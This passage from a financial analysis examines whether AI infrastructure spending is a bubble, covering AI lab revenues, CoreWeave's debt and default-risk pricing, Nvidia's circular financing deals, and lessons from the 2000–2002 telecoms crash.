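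These amounts cover only one year's purchases. If the companies kept spending $730 billion a year, by the fifth year they would need five times as much, or between $750 billion and $963 billion a year if their chips last five years. Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the largest cloud companies to earn strong returns. The combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic works out at about $108 billion a year.

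The gap is smaller than that comparison suggests, because many customers buy AI directly from the cloud companies. In the third quarter, AWS had revenue of $46 billion, up 39% from a year earlier, and Google Cloud had $30.7 billion, up 103%. Their combined quarterly revenue rose by about $29 billion, equivalent to $114 billion a year. Not all of that increase comes from AI, and the companies have to pay running costs out of it. But the increase covers only two of the four companies, and it comes mostly from data centres they paid for before the latest rise in spending.

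Adding the laboratories' revenue to the cloud companies' would count some money twice. When a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $58 of that to a cloud company, their combined revenue is $158, but customers have spent only $100. Investors also fund a large part of OpenAI's cloud bills, so some of the cloud companies' revenue doesn't come from AI users at all.

### Falling prices and cheap rivals

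Revenue also depends on what the laboratories can charge. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic, Jin reports. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Chinese companies also put pressure on prices. AI shares fell in July when Moonshot AI released its cheaper Kimi K3, according to Investing News Network's review of the year (2026).

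Selling more does not always make up for a lower price. Suppose a laboratory charges $100 for a batch of work that costs it $60 in computing, leaving $40 to pay for research and staff. If it halves the price, it loses $10 on every batch, and extra customers only increase the loss. If better chips and software also halve its computing costs, it keeps $20 per batch and must sell twice as many to have the same amount left for research and staff. Price cuts are therefore harmless if costs fall with them and demand grows fast enough, but a price war forces laboratories to cut prices whether or not their costs have fallen.

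Frontier laboratories may be earning money by helping cheaper rivals through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. The developer pays for those answers, so the laboratory counts them as sales. Asianet Newsable points out that Anthropic's amended prospectus gives no further detail on how much of its revenue comes from this. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, and success would reduce its revenue but delay the arrival of cheaper alternatives for its customers.

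AI can also reduce the profits that pay for it. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and its AI answers and chatbot do not yet earn as much as ordinary links. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said growing use of AI mode in search had slowed the growth of search advertising more than the company expected, according to Arab48.

### Whether heavy use will become profit

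Optimists think these problems are manageable because customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, told Investing News Network that, unlike in the dot-com era, the capacity companies are building now is in use. Anthropic's prospectus says that demand exceeds the company's available computing power. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Jassy projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

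Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Mint that fears about the spending are probably overblown. She argues that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are customers of the cloud companies, shows that people are willing to pay for AI. Her argument works well for Anthropic, whose customers nearly cover its costs. It is weaker for OpenAI, which charges less than its costs, so its growth doesn't show that people would pay enough to cover them. Only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week.

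Pessimists answer that costs have grown along with revenue. According to a commentary published by the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg (2026), OpenAI's operating loss keeps rising, and Anthropic could hardly cut its computing commitments without consequences. The commentary puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and its operating loss at nearly $21 billion, or $1.60 lost for each dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the adjusted loss was $1.09 for each dollar. The two loss figures may not be defined in exactly the same way, but OpenAI seems to be moving towards break-even, though it is still very far from it.

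The laboratories therefore have to keep growing until their revenue exceeds their costs. Anthropic may manage this even if its growth slows considerably, provided that prices don't fall much. OpenAI has much less room for a slowdown, because it depends on investors to cover its losses while it grows. In November it raised $11 billion, about as much as it lost in the third quarter, in the first part of a new funding round. The valuation was lower than it had sought.

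## CoreWeave and the borrowed money behind data centres

OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, and some of the companies that rent it computers depend on lenders. The most closely watched is CoreWeave, a neocloud that moved from cryptocurrency mining into cloud computing in 2019. In October 2026 the cost of insuring its debt rose to a level that, by a standard calculation, implied a 63% chance of default within five years. The real chance is probably lower, but CoreWeave owes nearly $47 billion, and its failure would hurt lenders, chip makers and other neoclouds.

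### A business that runs on loans

CoreWeave borrows money to buy Nvidia's chips and build data centres, then rents out the computing power, mostly on contracts that last several years. Suppose it borrows $1 billion for chips that bring in $400 million a year and cost $100 million a year to run. At 9% interest, repaying the loan over five years takes $257 million a year, which leaves $43 million. At 15%, repayments rise to $298 million, which leaves $2 million. A company like CoreWeave can therefore have plenty of customers and still be unable to expand if new loans become too expensive.

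A few customers provide most of CoreWeave's revenue. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of it in 2025, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), a German report on the company's bonds. Meta has since committed $35 billion and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate from October that about two-thirds of CoreWeave's contracted future revenue came from customers with investment-grade ratings, which credit agencies give to fairly safe borrowers.

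CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $709 million. Before depreciation and certain other costs, it earned $2.26 billion, more than twice its net interest expense of $846 million. After those costs, its operating profit was $207 million, about a quarter of the interest. How long its chips can be rented out therefore matters even more to CoreWeave than to a company like Alphabet, which also has advertising profits.

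CoreWeave told analysts that rental prices for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30–50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Nvidia launched Ampere in 2020, so some of these chips have already outlasted the useful life that sceptics predicted. But the figures come from the company and reflect a shortage.

CoreWeave's debt has grown quickly. The company owed about $35.1 billion at the end of June, plus $16.5 billion in lease liabilities, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). Reports that put the total above $50 billion usually include those leases. By the end of September, the debt excluding leases was $46.8 billion. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that CoreWeave spent $23.6 billion on capital assets in the first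 nine months of the year, while its operations generated $5.6 billion in cash. Lenders and investors had to supply most of the remaining $18 billion.

Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, argues that CoreWeave's pre-tax return on its invested capital is only 2–3%, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The company's own figures give a similar result. At the quarter's rate, its adjusted operating profit is $1.5 billion a year, about 3% of its combined debt and shareholders' equity, while its interest bill is about 7% of its debt. The return should improve as more data centres open, because CoreWeave is paying for buildings that don't yet earn rent. Only 1.7 of its 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power were in use at the end of September. Executives expect an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028.

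### What a 16% yield implies about default

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets if the borrower pays everything on time. One of CoreWeave's bonds pays $9.75 a year on a face value of $100 and matures in October 2031. On 15 October its price fell to $78.65, according to Teleborsa's *CoreWeave, rischio default ai massimi storici* (2026). A buyer at that price would earn 12.4% a year in interest, plus a gain of $21.35 when CoreWeave repaid the full $100, for a total yield of 16.2%. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5.2% at the time, so investors wanted roughly 11 percentage points more to lend to CoreWeave than to the US government.

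Investors can also insure against default with a credit default swap, which pays out if the borrower fails to pay. KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report, put the cost for CoreWeave that week at about 1,200 basis points, or 12% of the insured debt per year.

The standard approximation turns that price into a default rate:

yearly default rate = extra yield ÷ (1 − share recovered)

The share recovered is the part of the debt that lenders eventually get back after a default, which analysts commonly assume is 40%. With an extra yield of 12 points, the yearly default rate is 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20, or 20%. An investor who lent $100 to each of 100 companies like CoreWeave would earn an extra $1,200 a year and lose $60 on each default, and so would break even if 20 of them defaulted that year.

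The rate applies only to companies that have not already defaulted, so the five-year chance is less than 5 × 20%:

five-year chance = 1 − e^(−0.20 × 5) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Minevich (2026) gives the same figure in a Fortune commentary, *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, and credits Reuters. Other sources said "more than 60%". ABC Money explains that dealers quoted different prices. The lowest figure widely reported that day, 1,038 basis points, implies 58%.

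The estimate also assumes that bondholders would recover 40% in a default. Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds might recover less, because the company has pledged many of its chips to other lenders. If they recovered only 20%, the same price would imply a lower chance of default, 53%, because each default would cost investors more and fewer defaults would cancel out the extra yield.

More importantly, the calculation treats the whole extra yield as payment for expected losses, but investors also demand a premium for bearing risk, especially when defaults are likely to come while their other investments are losing money too. This premium is easier to see in the prices for safer companies. The table applies the same formula to early November prices from UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

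| Company | Yearly cost of insurance | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.39% | 11% |
| Oracle | 2.98% | 22% |
| CoreWeave | 11.55% | 62% |

A one-in-nine chance of default is hard to believe for a company as profitable as Nvidia, so a large part of the price is probably a premium on top of expected losses. The same is probably true of CoreWeave. If the premium made up 4 of its 12 points, for example, its five-year chance of default would be 49%.

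Traders on the prediction market Polymarket were more optimistic in November, Protos reports, putting the chance that CoreWeave would go bankrupt at 18% by 2027 and 28% by 2029. The shorter period explains part of the difference. If "by 2029" means the end of that year, a default rate of 20% would give about 46%, not 63%. A company can also default without going bankrupt, for instance by persuading lenders to accept late payment. A risk premium in the bond prices would help to explain the remaining gap.

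### The pullback from borrowing

A fall in the price of CoreWeave's bonds makes new borrowing more expensive, though the interest it pays on existing bonds stays the same. The company plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026. On 10 November its executives said they would stop selling unsecured debt while yields stayed so high. Gulf News reports that finance chief Nitin Agrawal expects the parent company to borrow less than $5 billion through 2027.

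CoreWeave still plans to borrow. Several of its earlier loans went to subsidiaries that each own particular chips and customer contracts, and a limit on the parent company's debt would not necessarily restrict such loans. The day after the results, the company was preparing a $4 billion loan with an investment-grade rating, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave's Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. The chief executive, Michael Intrator, expected the company to pay 7% to 7.5% on it, about half the yield on its bonds.

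Intrator said that advance payments from customers and help from hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of CoreWeave's spending in 2027. He expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Analysts expect capital expenditure of about $50 billion a year from 2027, so $9 billion would cover a little over two months of that spending. Prepayments also shift risk to customers, who can lose their money if CoreWeave fails, and Nvidia's help would leave it even more exposed to a company it already supplies and partly owns.

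Bond investors welcomed the news. By 12 November the 2031 bonds had recovered to $82.25, but that still meant a yield of about 15%.

### Nvidia as supplier, investor and guarantor

Nvidia is CoreWeave's main chip supplier and owns nearly 10% of it. In one deal, Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares to help it build faster. CoreWeave then buys more of Nvidia's chips, so some of the money returns to Nvidia as sales.

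Nvidia has also agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until April 2032. Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) values the agreement at "at least" $6.3 billion, while Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* says "up to" that amount. At the third-quarter rate, $6.3 billion is about five months of CoreWeave's revenue. The agreement would help if a few data halls stood empty, but it could not replace a customer the size of Microsoft for long.

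OpenAI and Anthropic also buy or rent Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic (Liu and Mishra, *Who's paying whom?*, 2026). Some reports still mention a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, but that figure comes from a September 2025 letter of intent, and Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* (2026) warns against treating it as money Nvidia paid.

The largest commitment is Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's leases at a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own the site, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. If OpenAI stops paying, the owner can look for another tenant or sell. If the new lease or sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). For example, if the minimum for one lease were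 $20 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $12 billion, Nvidia would pay $8 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, but could repay little if it were insolvent.

Accounts differ on whether the guarantee also covers rent. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) says it protects only the value of the data centres. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2026) says it also covers part of the lease and power payments.

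The Ohio deal is circular financing, even if the site turns out to be a good investment, because Nvidia is guaranteeing a customer's rent so that the customer can buy its products. Nvidia is the site's exclusive chip supplier, and Jensen Huang, who was its chief executive until he resigned on 12 November, expected the site to bring in as much as $200 billion of revenue. Huang denied that the deal was circular financing and said that Nvidia was securing sites where OpenAI could install several generations of Nvidia's chips.

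Circular deals can commit a customer to spend more than the supplier invests in it. In February, Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it conditional, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its contract with Amazon's cloud business. Even if OpenAI received the full $50 billion and spent it all on that contract, it would need another $50 billion from customers or other investors.

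### How common circular deals are

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) tried to measure such arrangements in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a bulletin published on 1 October. Its economists studied 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics*, 28.7% of these companies' investment, by value, went to other AI companies, and 55.2% of the investment they received came from other AI companies.

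Only part of that money is circular. The BIS called a deal circular if the companies also had a supplier–customer relationship at some point in the period, so a chip maker's stake in an AI start-up it never trades with doesn't count. Only about 16% of the deals between AI companies met that test, but they accounted for 46.4% of the value. Boursorama adds that in 64% of circular relationships, the investor put money into a company that bought its products.

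If a chip maker puts $1 billion into a $10 billion funding round for one of its customers, the BIS counts the whole $10 billion as circular, even if the other investors have never sold the customer anything. The 46.4% is therefore an upper estimate of how much of the money comes from trading partners. It also does not measure whether the customer spent the money on the investor's products.

These ties are much less common elsewhere. In a broad sample of American companies, one partner owned shares in the other in only 3.3% of supplier–customer relationships. In AI computing and infrastructure, 15.2% of supplier–customer relationships also involved financing.

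### Who else is lending

Morgan Stanley forecasts nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt for 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, Minevich reports. The hyperscalers alone had borrowed $296 billion by early November, according to Goldman Sachs, so much of the borrowing is by companies with large profits from other businesses. Bank of America expects the total to rise to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall to $531 billion in 2028, still slightly more than the bank's own figure for 2026.

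Private credit funds, which lend money from pension funds and other large investors, provided CoreWeave with $2.3 billion in 2023, secured by chips, and $7.5 billion in 2024. They also anchored an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026. The investment company Carlyle estimates that private credit may have to lend about $1 trillion for AI computing, more than half of what the private credit industry now manages. Pension savers can be exposed to this debt without knowing it. According to an Open Markets Institute report summarised in *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026), financiers are repackaging data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds and university endowments.

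Competition may push companies into borrowing too much. In a BIS study from July, the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul argues that each company invests heavily because a few winners will take most of the rewards. Companies that borrow can build sooner, so those with the riskiest financing have an advantage, according to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*. A company that waited for customers and cash before building might lose both to a rival with more debt.

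### How one missed payment could spread

Suppose a neocloud takes in $10 billion a year. It spends $4 billion on running costs and $5 billion on interest and loan repayments, which leaves $1 billion. An AI laboratory that provides a quarter of its revenue then runs out of money. The trouble could spread in five steps:

1. The neocloud loses $2.5 billion a year in rent but owes its lenders the same amount as before. Even a small saving on electricity would leave it more than $1 billion short.
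2. It offers the idle chips to other customers. The laboratory probably rented from several companies, so they all have idle chips at the same time, and rents fall. Healthy neoclouds lose income too as their own contracts come up for renewal.
3. Lenders find that the chips they hold as security are worth less. They charge more for new loans or refuse to renew old ones, and some neoclouds default.
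4. Neoclouds cancel or postpone orders for new chips. Their supplier loses sales, and its shares in the laboratory and the neoclouds lose value. It may also have to pay out on its guarantees.
5. The supplier has less money to invest in its other customers, so they order fewer chips, and building slows further.

This supplier runs much the same risk as some telecoms equipment makers did in the 1990s when they lent customers the money to buy their products.

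The chain could also start with the hyperscalers. According to Infostart's *Az AI-boom globális pénzügyi összeomláshoz vezethet* (2026), the BIS warned in its annual report in June that if hyperscalers cut back construction, companies further down the supply chain would lose money almost immediately and struggle to repay their loans. CoreWeave would be vulnerable because so much of its revenue has come from Microsoft.

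Lenders may not know how large their losses are until late in a crash. Quartz (2026) reports the BIS's concern that companies disclose little about circular deals and might pledge the same asset several times. If two lenders each thought they had a claim on the same $1 billion of chips, together they could recover at most half of what they expected. Martin reports a worst case sketched by Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard, in which an AI crash causes up to $200 billion in credit losses and a wave of defaults on technology debt. Perkins had to guess at much of this because nobody has a complete record of who lent what to whom.

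October's market fall was a mild version of the third step. Shares in Nebius, another neocloud, fell sharply along with CoreWeave's, although CoreWeave had not missed a payment. Max Frumes of the credit research firm 9fin called CoreWeave the "canary in the coal mine" and expected other AI debt to follow it into distress, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*.

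### What could stop the chain

Other investors thought the market had overreacted. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore argued that a higher bond yield doesn't prove that CoreWeave's business model has stopped working, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave stock, bond set for weekly plunge*. Lenders were also still funding AI. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion in the week or so after 29 October. But investors were choosier, preferring projects that were nearly finished.

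Strong suppliers can absorb some of the losses. Nvidia is still highly profitable, and in Ohio it could take over a lease instead of leaving the building empty. Nvidia's guarantee can't cause a crisis in 2027, because it takes effect only as each lease begins, and the first capacity isn't due until 2028. After that, Nvidia would be most likely to have to pay when data centres were hard to rent out, which is probably when its chip sales would be falling too.

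Contracts protect the neoclouds as well. Microsoft and Meta can't stop paying CoreWeave just because AI shares have fallen, and both can afford to pay. Intrator told staff that the company's contracted future revenue more than covers its debts. That revenue, $132.5 billion, is nearly three times the debts, but CoreWeave has to spend much of it on running costs and on chips it has yet to buy. It must also open its data centres on time to earn the money. A contract with OpenAI is less secure than one with Microsoft, because a court can't make an insolvent customer pay in full. OpenAI's commitments are at most about a sixth of CoreWeave's contracted revenue, so losing them would be serious but might not bankrupt the company.

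Supplier finance can also support real demand. A chip maker can see how heavily a customer uses its chips, so it may know better than a bank whether the customer's growth is genuine. Its investment then lets the customer serve users who would otherwise have to wait. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, and Intrator says it could sell all its capacity today. Brett Knoblauch of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald argues in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026) that limits on new data centres could even help CoreWeave, because existing ones would become more valuable.

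If a laboratory failed during such a shortage, other customers would probably take over its chips within weeks, and perhaps only its own investors would lose money. If it failed because users had stopped paying for AI, several neoclouds would need new customers at the same time and would find few. The research firm Gartner expects something closer to the second case. It predicts that data-centre operators will need $8.5 trillion through 2030, while AI brings in only $3.6 trillion, and that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently. Richer companies could take over some of these and pay their debts, so the forecast doesn't mean that 80% will default.

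## The telecoms and dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002

If most neoclouds lose their independence, they will repeat the experience of many telephone and internet companies about 25 years ago. In the late 1990s investors put huge sums into websites, known as dot-coms, and the networks that would carry their traffic. The network companies are the better comparison for AI data centres, because they spent heavily on cables and equipment before they had customers, and borrowed much of the money.

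The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, rose more than fivefold between 1995 and its peak of 5,048 on 10 March 2000. By 23 May it had fallen 37%. It then recovered to about 4,275 in July, 15% below its peak. Anyone who bought then, thinking the crash was over, had lost 74% by 9 October 2002, when the index closed at 1,114, 78% below its peak. It did not pass its 2000 high until 2015.

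### Cables without customers

Congress opened American local telephone markets to competition in 1996, and many new carriers began building networks. Others laid long-distance fibre-optic cable. Executives at WorldCom's internet division helped spread the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and about eightfold at the rate Odlyzko found.

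Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light along one strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. Common estimates from 2001 and 2002 were that less than 5% of long-distance fibre was in use. This exaggerates the waste, because a company that has dug a trench can add spare strands cheaply. But rival companies had dug trenches along the same routes, and competition pushed prices too low for many of them to repay their debts.

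Equipment makers kept the boom going by lending to their customers. Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment, had promised about $8 billion of credit by 2000. One borrower was Winstar, which used radio links to connect office buildings to its network. Winstar spent Lucent's loans on Lucent's products, and Lucent reported the sales. A US appeals court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't yet need, to make Lucent's revenue look higher. Lucent refused to lend more in April 2001, and Winstar went bankrupt within days, owing Lucent hundreds of millions of dollars.

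Some carriers also sold each other the right to use their fibre and reported revenue from the deals, even when the payments largely cancelled out. Global Crossing, one of these carriers, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as capital expenditure, which spread them over many years and made its current profits look higher. The cloud companies' assumptions about how long chips last could have a similar effect, but the companies publish these assumptions, so investors can redo the calculation, which WorldCom's investors couldn't do.

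### How fast each part fell

Share prices, funding and investment all fell steeply, but at different times. The figures for venture capital (money invested in young companies) and telecoms investment are approximate.

| What fell | At its height | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,048 in March 2000 | 3,165 in May 2000; 1,114 in October 2002 |
| US venture capital | $105 billion in 2000 | $40 billion in 2001; $22 billion in 2002 |
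| Cisco's quarterly revenue | $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 | $4.7 billion in the next quarter |
| US telecoms investment | nearly $120 billion in 2000 | over $100 billion in 2001; $70 billion in 2002; under $60 billion in 2003 |

Cisco, which made equipment that directs internet traffic, had its best quarter ten months after share prices peaked. Its customers were still spending money they had raised earlier and finishing networks they had begun. Then its revenue fell 30% in three months, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it did not expect to sell.

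The carriers' combined investment fell by about 40% within two years and by half within three. Together with the many bankruptcies, that would count as a collapse under the definition used for the second claim. Telecoms investment had reached a record in 2000, just before the fall, so the cloud companies' record spending in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence about 2027.

### How often booming industries crash

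One crash can't show how often booms end badly, but *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) looked for every comparable rise in the share prices of American industries between 1928 and 2012. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel prize-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. The researchers divided the stock market into 48 industries and left out any with fewer than ten companies. They counted a boom when an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from a slump, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years.

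They found 40 booms, and 21 of them (53%) ended in a crash, which they defined as a fall of at least 40% beginning within two years of the date when the industry first qualified as a boom. The crash rate was 20% among industries that had beaten the market by only 50 percentage points, and 80% (12 of 15) among those that had beaten it by 150. Most of the crashes were sudden, and in 17 of the 21 the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

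Fama was still right about average returns. The booming industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years, while the others gained 46%, so an investor who bought all 40 would have roughly broken even. The timing was also hard to predict. Computer hardware shares qualified as a boom in March 1999, then rose another 113% over 17 months before they crashed. Healthcare shares qualified in April 1978 and were 70% higher two years later. *AI Bubble*, an article from the Chinese business school CEIBS, gives the example of Julian Robertson, who foresaw the dot-com crash but closed his investment fund just before it came.

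The 80% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 15 cases, 12 of which crashed. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 96%, and it assumes that the cases are independent. In the full sample, four of the late-1990s booms were in computer hardware, software, electronics and measuring equipment, which were all parts of the same technology boom. If the 15 cases were really eight separate booms, six of which crashed, the interval would be about 35% to 97%.

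Greenwood and colleagues checked their results on 107 booms in other countries, and 53 crashed, almost the same proportion as in the United States. This is useful support, but the foreign data include the dot-com boom many times, in countries from Australia to Sweden. In both samples, crashes were more likely after booms in which volatility rose and companies sold many new shares. AI companies, including Alphabet and Anthropic, have also been selling new shares. Fast revenue growth did not help to identify which American booms would survive, so Anthropic's growth is not much reassurance about its share price.

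This test is awkward to apply to AI because AI companies make up so much of the market they are compared with. If an industry starts at 10% of the market and triples while everything else stays flat, it beats the market by 180 percentage points. If it starts at 40%, the same rise lifts the whole market by 80%, and the industry beats it by only 120 points. The test could therefore understate how unusual the AI boom is. It also measures only share prices, not whether companies kept investing.

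### Measuring a bubble from the news

In November 2026, researchers at London Business School and the University of Cambridge estimated up to a 97% chance that AI shares had been in a bubble in September. Marco Grotteria, Afonso Alves Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis based their estimate on articles in The Economist instead of share prices. They used language models to score nearly 796,000 articles, about 60% of which discussed financial markets, for signs of speculation. Five signs were especially informative: strong speculative stories, warnings from regulators, evidence of excessive speculation, worries about valuations, and descriptions of a boom or euphoria.

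The researchers combined the scores into a monthly index and compared it with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries, from British railways in the 1840s to the housing boom before 2008. They later extended the analysis to September 2026, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *170 yıllık finans tarihi incelendi*. The 97% comes from their preferred model. Two alternative models, which weighted the same scores differently, each gave about 40%. All three results were far above their historical averages and close to or above the level of the late 1990s. Someone with no reason to prefer any of the models could average them and get 59%.

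Portfolio's *Közel a piaci összeomlás egy friss tanulmány szerint, évekig tarthat a hatása* (2026), a Hungarian summary, describes how well the preferred index worked on past bubbles. When the researchers compared a random bubble month with a random ordinary month, the index was higher in the bubble month 74% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. For the dot-com bubble the figure was 94%. The index is helpful but often wrong, and a 97% estimate from it depends heavily on the September reading having been extreme.

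The researchers also found that journalists raise too many false alarms. Past articles implied an average chance of about 20% that a severe crash would come within six months, but one came only 5.7% of the time. Warnings were unusually numerous during bubbles. When the index rose, the Nasdaq tended to do worse over the next one or two years, even after the researchers allowed for valuations, interest rates and inflation. They acknowledge that the language models had been trained on text about famous crashes, which may have influenced the scores the models gave old articles. If so, the index would look more accurate on past bubbles than it would have been at the time.

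The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, points out that none of the study's figures, including the 97%, measures the chance of an imminent crash. According to Portfolio, the researchers note that warnings often come months or years before prices peak. Bybee (2023), who also used language models to read old news, gives the general approach some support. He studied a century of industry booms and found that crashes were more likely in industries that were more exposed to swings in economic sentiment.

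Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, finds all the talk of a bubble reassuring because she remembers the 1990s as very different. Lamont shows in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* that her memory is wrong. Journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999, and newspapers had also argued openly about speculation in 1929. But heavy coverage doesn't mean that a crash is close. *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, a post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, describes research which found that articles calling the internet company Yahoo's shares a bubble became more frequent about a year before the shares peaked.

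Economic data can also point to a bubble without suggesting that it is about to end. In October 2026 Yardeni Research rated the conditions for an AI bubble at 83 out of 100, but the pressures that usually end one at only 34, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni’s Meter Sees AI Bubble, But No Burst Yet*. A similar combination had occurred in 54 quarters since 1965, and a bear market followed within two years in only 9% of them. When both ratings were high, the figure was 42%. In Yardeni's tests, credit and interest rates were better guides to timing than share valuations. The yield on two-year US government bonds had risen by 1.15 percentage points since its low in December, compared with rises of 2 to 3.5 points before the downturns that followed 2000 and 2006.

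Nine per cent of 54 quarters is about five, and neighbouring quarters can belong to the same boom, so this estimate is no more reliable than the one from 15 industries. The firm also built the tool with Anthropic's Claude and calls it a work in progress. Still, the tool's approach is better suited than a valuation test to judging whether a boom could end quickly. In *Valuing AI*, for example, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend, and says only that the American market will fall back "sooner or later".

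Economists at the European Central Bank argued in August that AI shares could fall sharply whether current valuations are rational or speculative, according to Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026). Suppose investors reasonably think a share is equally likely to be worth $200 or $20. A price of $110 is fair, but it will fall by more than 80% if the share turns out to be worth $20.

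### How the AI boom differs

**Use of capacity.** Most long-distance fibre was idle when the telecoms companies failed, whereas CoreWeave says it could sell all its computing power today, and rents for its older chips have been rising. This makes a quick collapse less likely, because a data centre that loses one customer can find another. But OpenAI could not keep renting as much computing power if investors stopped covering its losses. More efficient models could also create spare capacity by getting more work out of chips that companies have already bought, just as sending extra colours of light down each fibre did in the telecoms networks. Cheaper AI might then attract enough new use to take up that capacity, but internet traffic was doubling every year in 2001 and the carriers still failed.

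**Profits of the main suppliers.** *The Intelligence is Artificial. The Bubble Looks Real*, an October 2025 article by econjared, reports that the seven largest technology companies earned a return on shareholders' equity of 68% in the previous year, more than double that of the top eight companies at the height of the dot-com boom. It adds that, except at Nvidia, almost all of their profit growth came from businesses other than AI. The companies can use those profits to pay their debts if AI disappoints, which makes a wave of defaults less likely. But the profits protect AI investment less, because a company that doesn't need AI to survive can stop investing in it.

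Nvidia's profits are less reassuring, because they depend on other companies' investment. Cisco was also very profitable in 2000, but its sales still fell suddenly. Its shares lost almost 90% of their value and took 25 years to recover. Nvidia's sales also depend on a few very large buyers. If Amazon and Microsoft alone halved their planned capital spending, the total for the four largest cloud companies would fall by about a quarter. No two carriers had that much influence over the boom in the 1990s.

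**Life of the assets.** Fibre can last for decades, and the companies that bought bankrupt networks cheaply could use them for years. AI chips may earn good rents for only three to six years. This gives their owners less time to repay loans, and lenders lose more if they seize old chips after a default, so a credit crisis could develop faster than it did in telecoms. But a surplus of chips would disappear sooner. Suppose companies own 30% more capacity than customers need, and demand stays flat. If a fifth of the chips go out of use each year and nobody buys new ones, the surplus is gone in about 14 months, compared with nearly six years for assets that last 25 years, as fibre might. A fall in AI investment could therefore be steeper and shorter than the telecoms slump.

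**Dependence on debt.** The new carriers of the 1990s had little income, so they had to stop building when lenders lost confidence. The largest cloud companies still pay for most of their building from their own cash. CoreWeave can't, and it also relies on its chip supplier for support, much as Winstar relied on Lucent. If lenders withdrew, neoclouds such as CoreWeave could fail about as quickly as the carriers did, while the largest cloud companies could go on building for as long as their boards thought it worthwhile. The neoclouds also depend partly on those boards, since Microsoft and Meta are among CoreWeave's largest customers and can take their business elsewhere when their contracts end.

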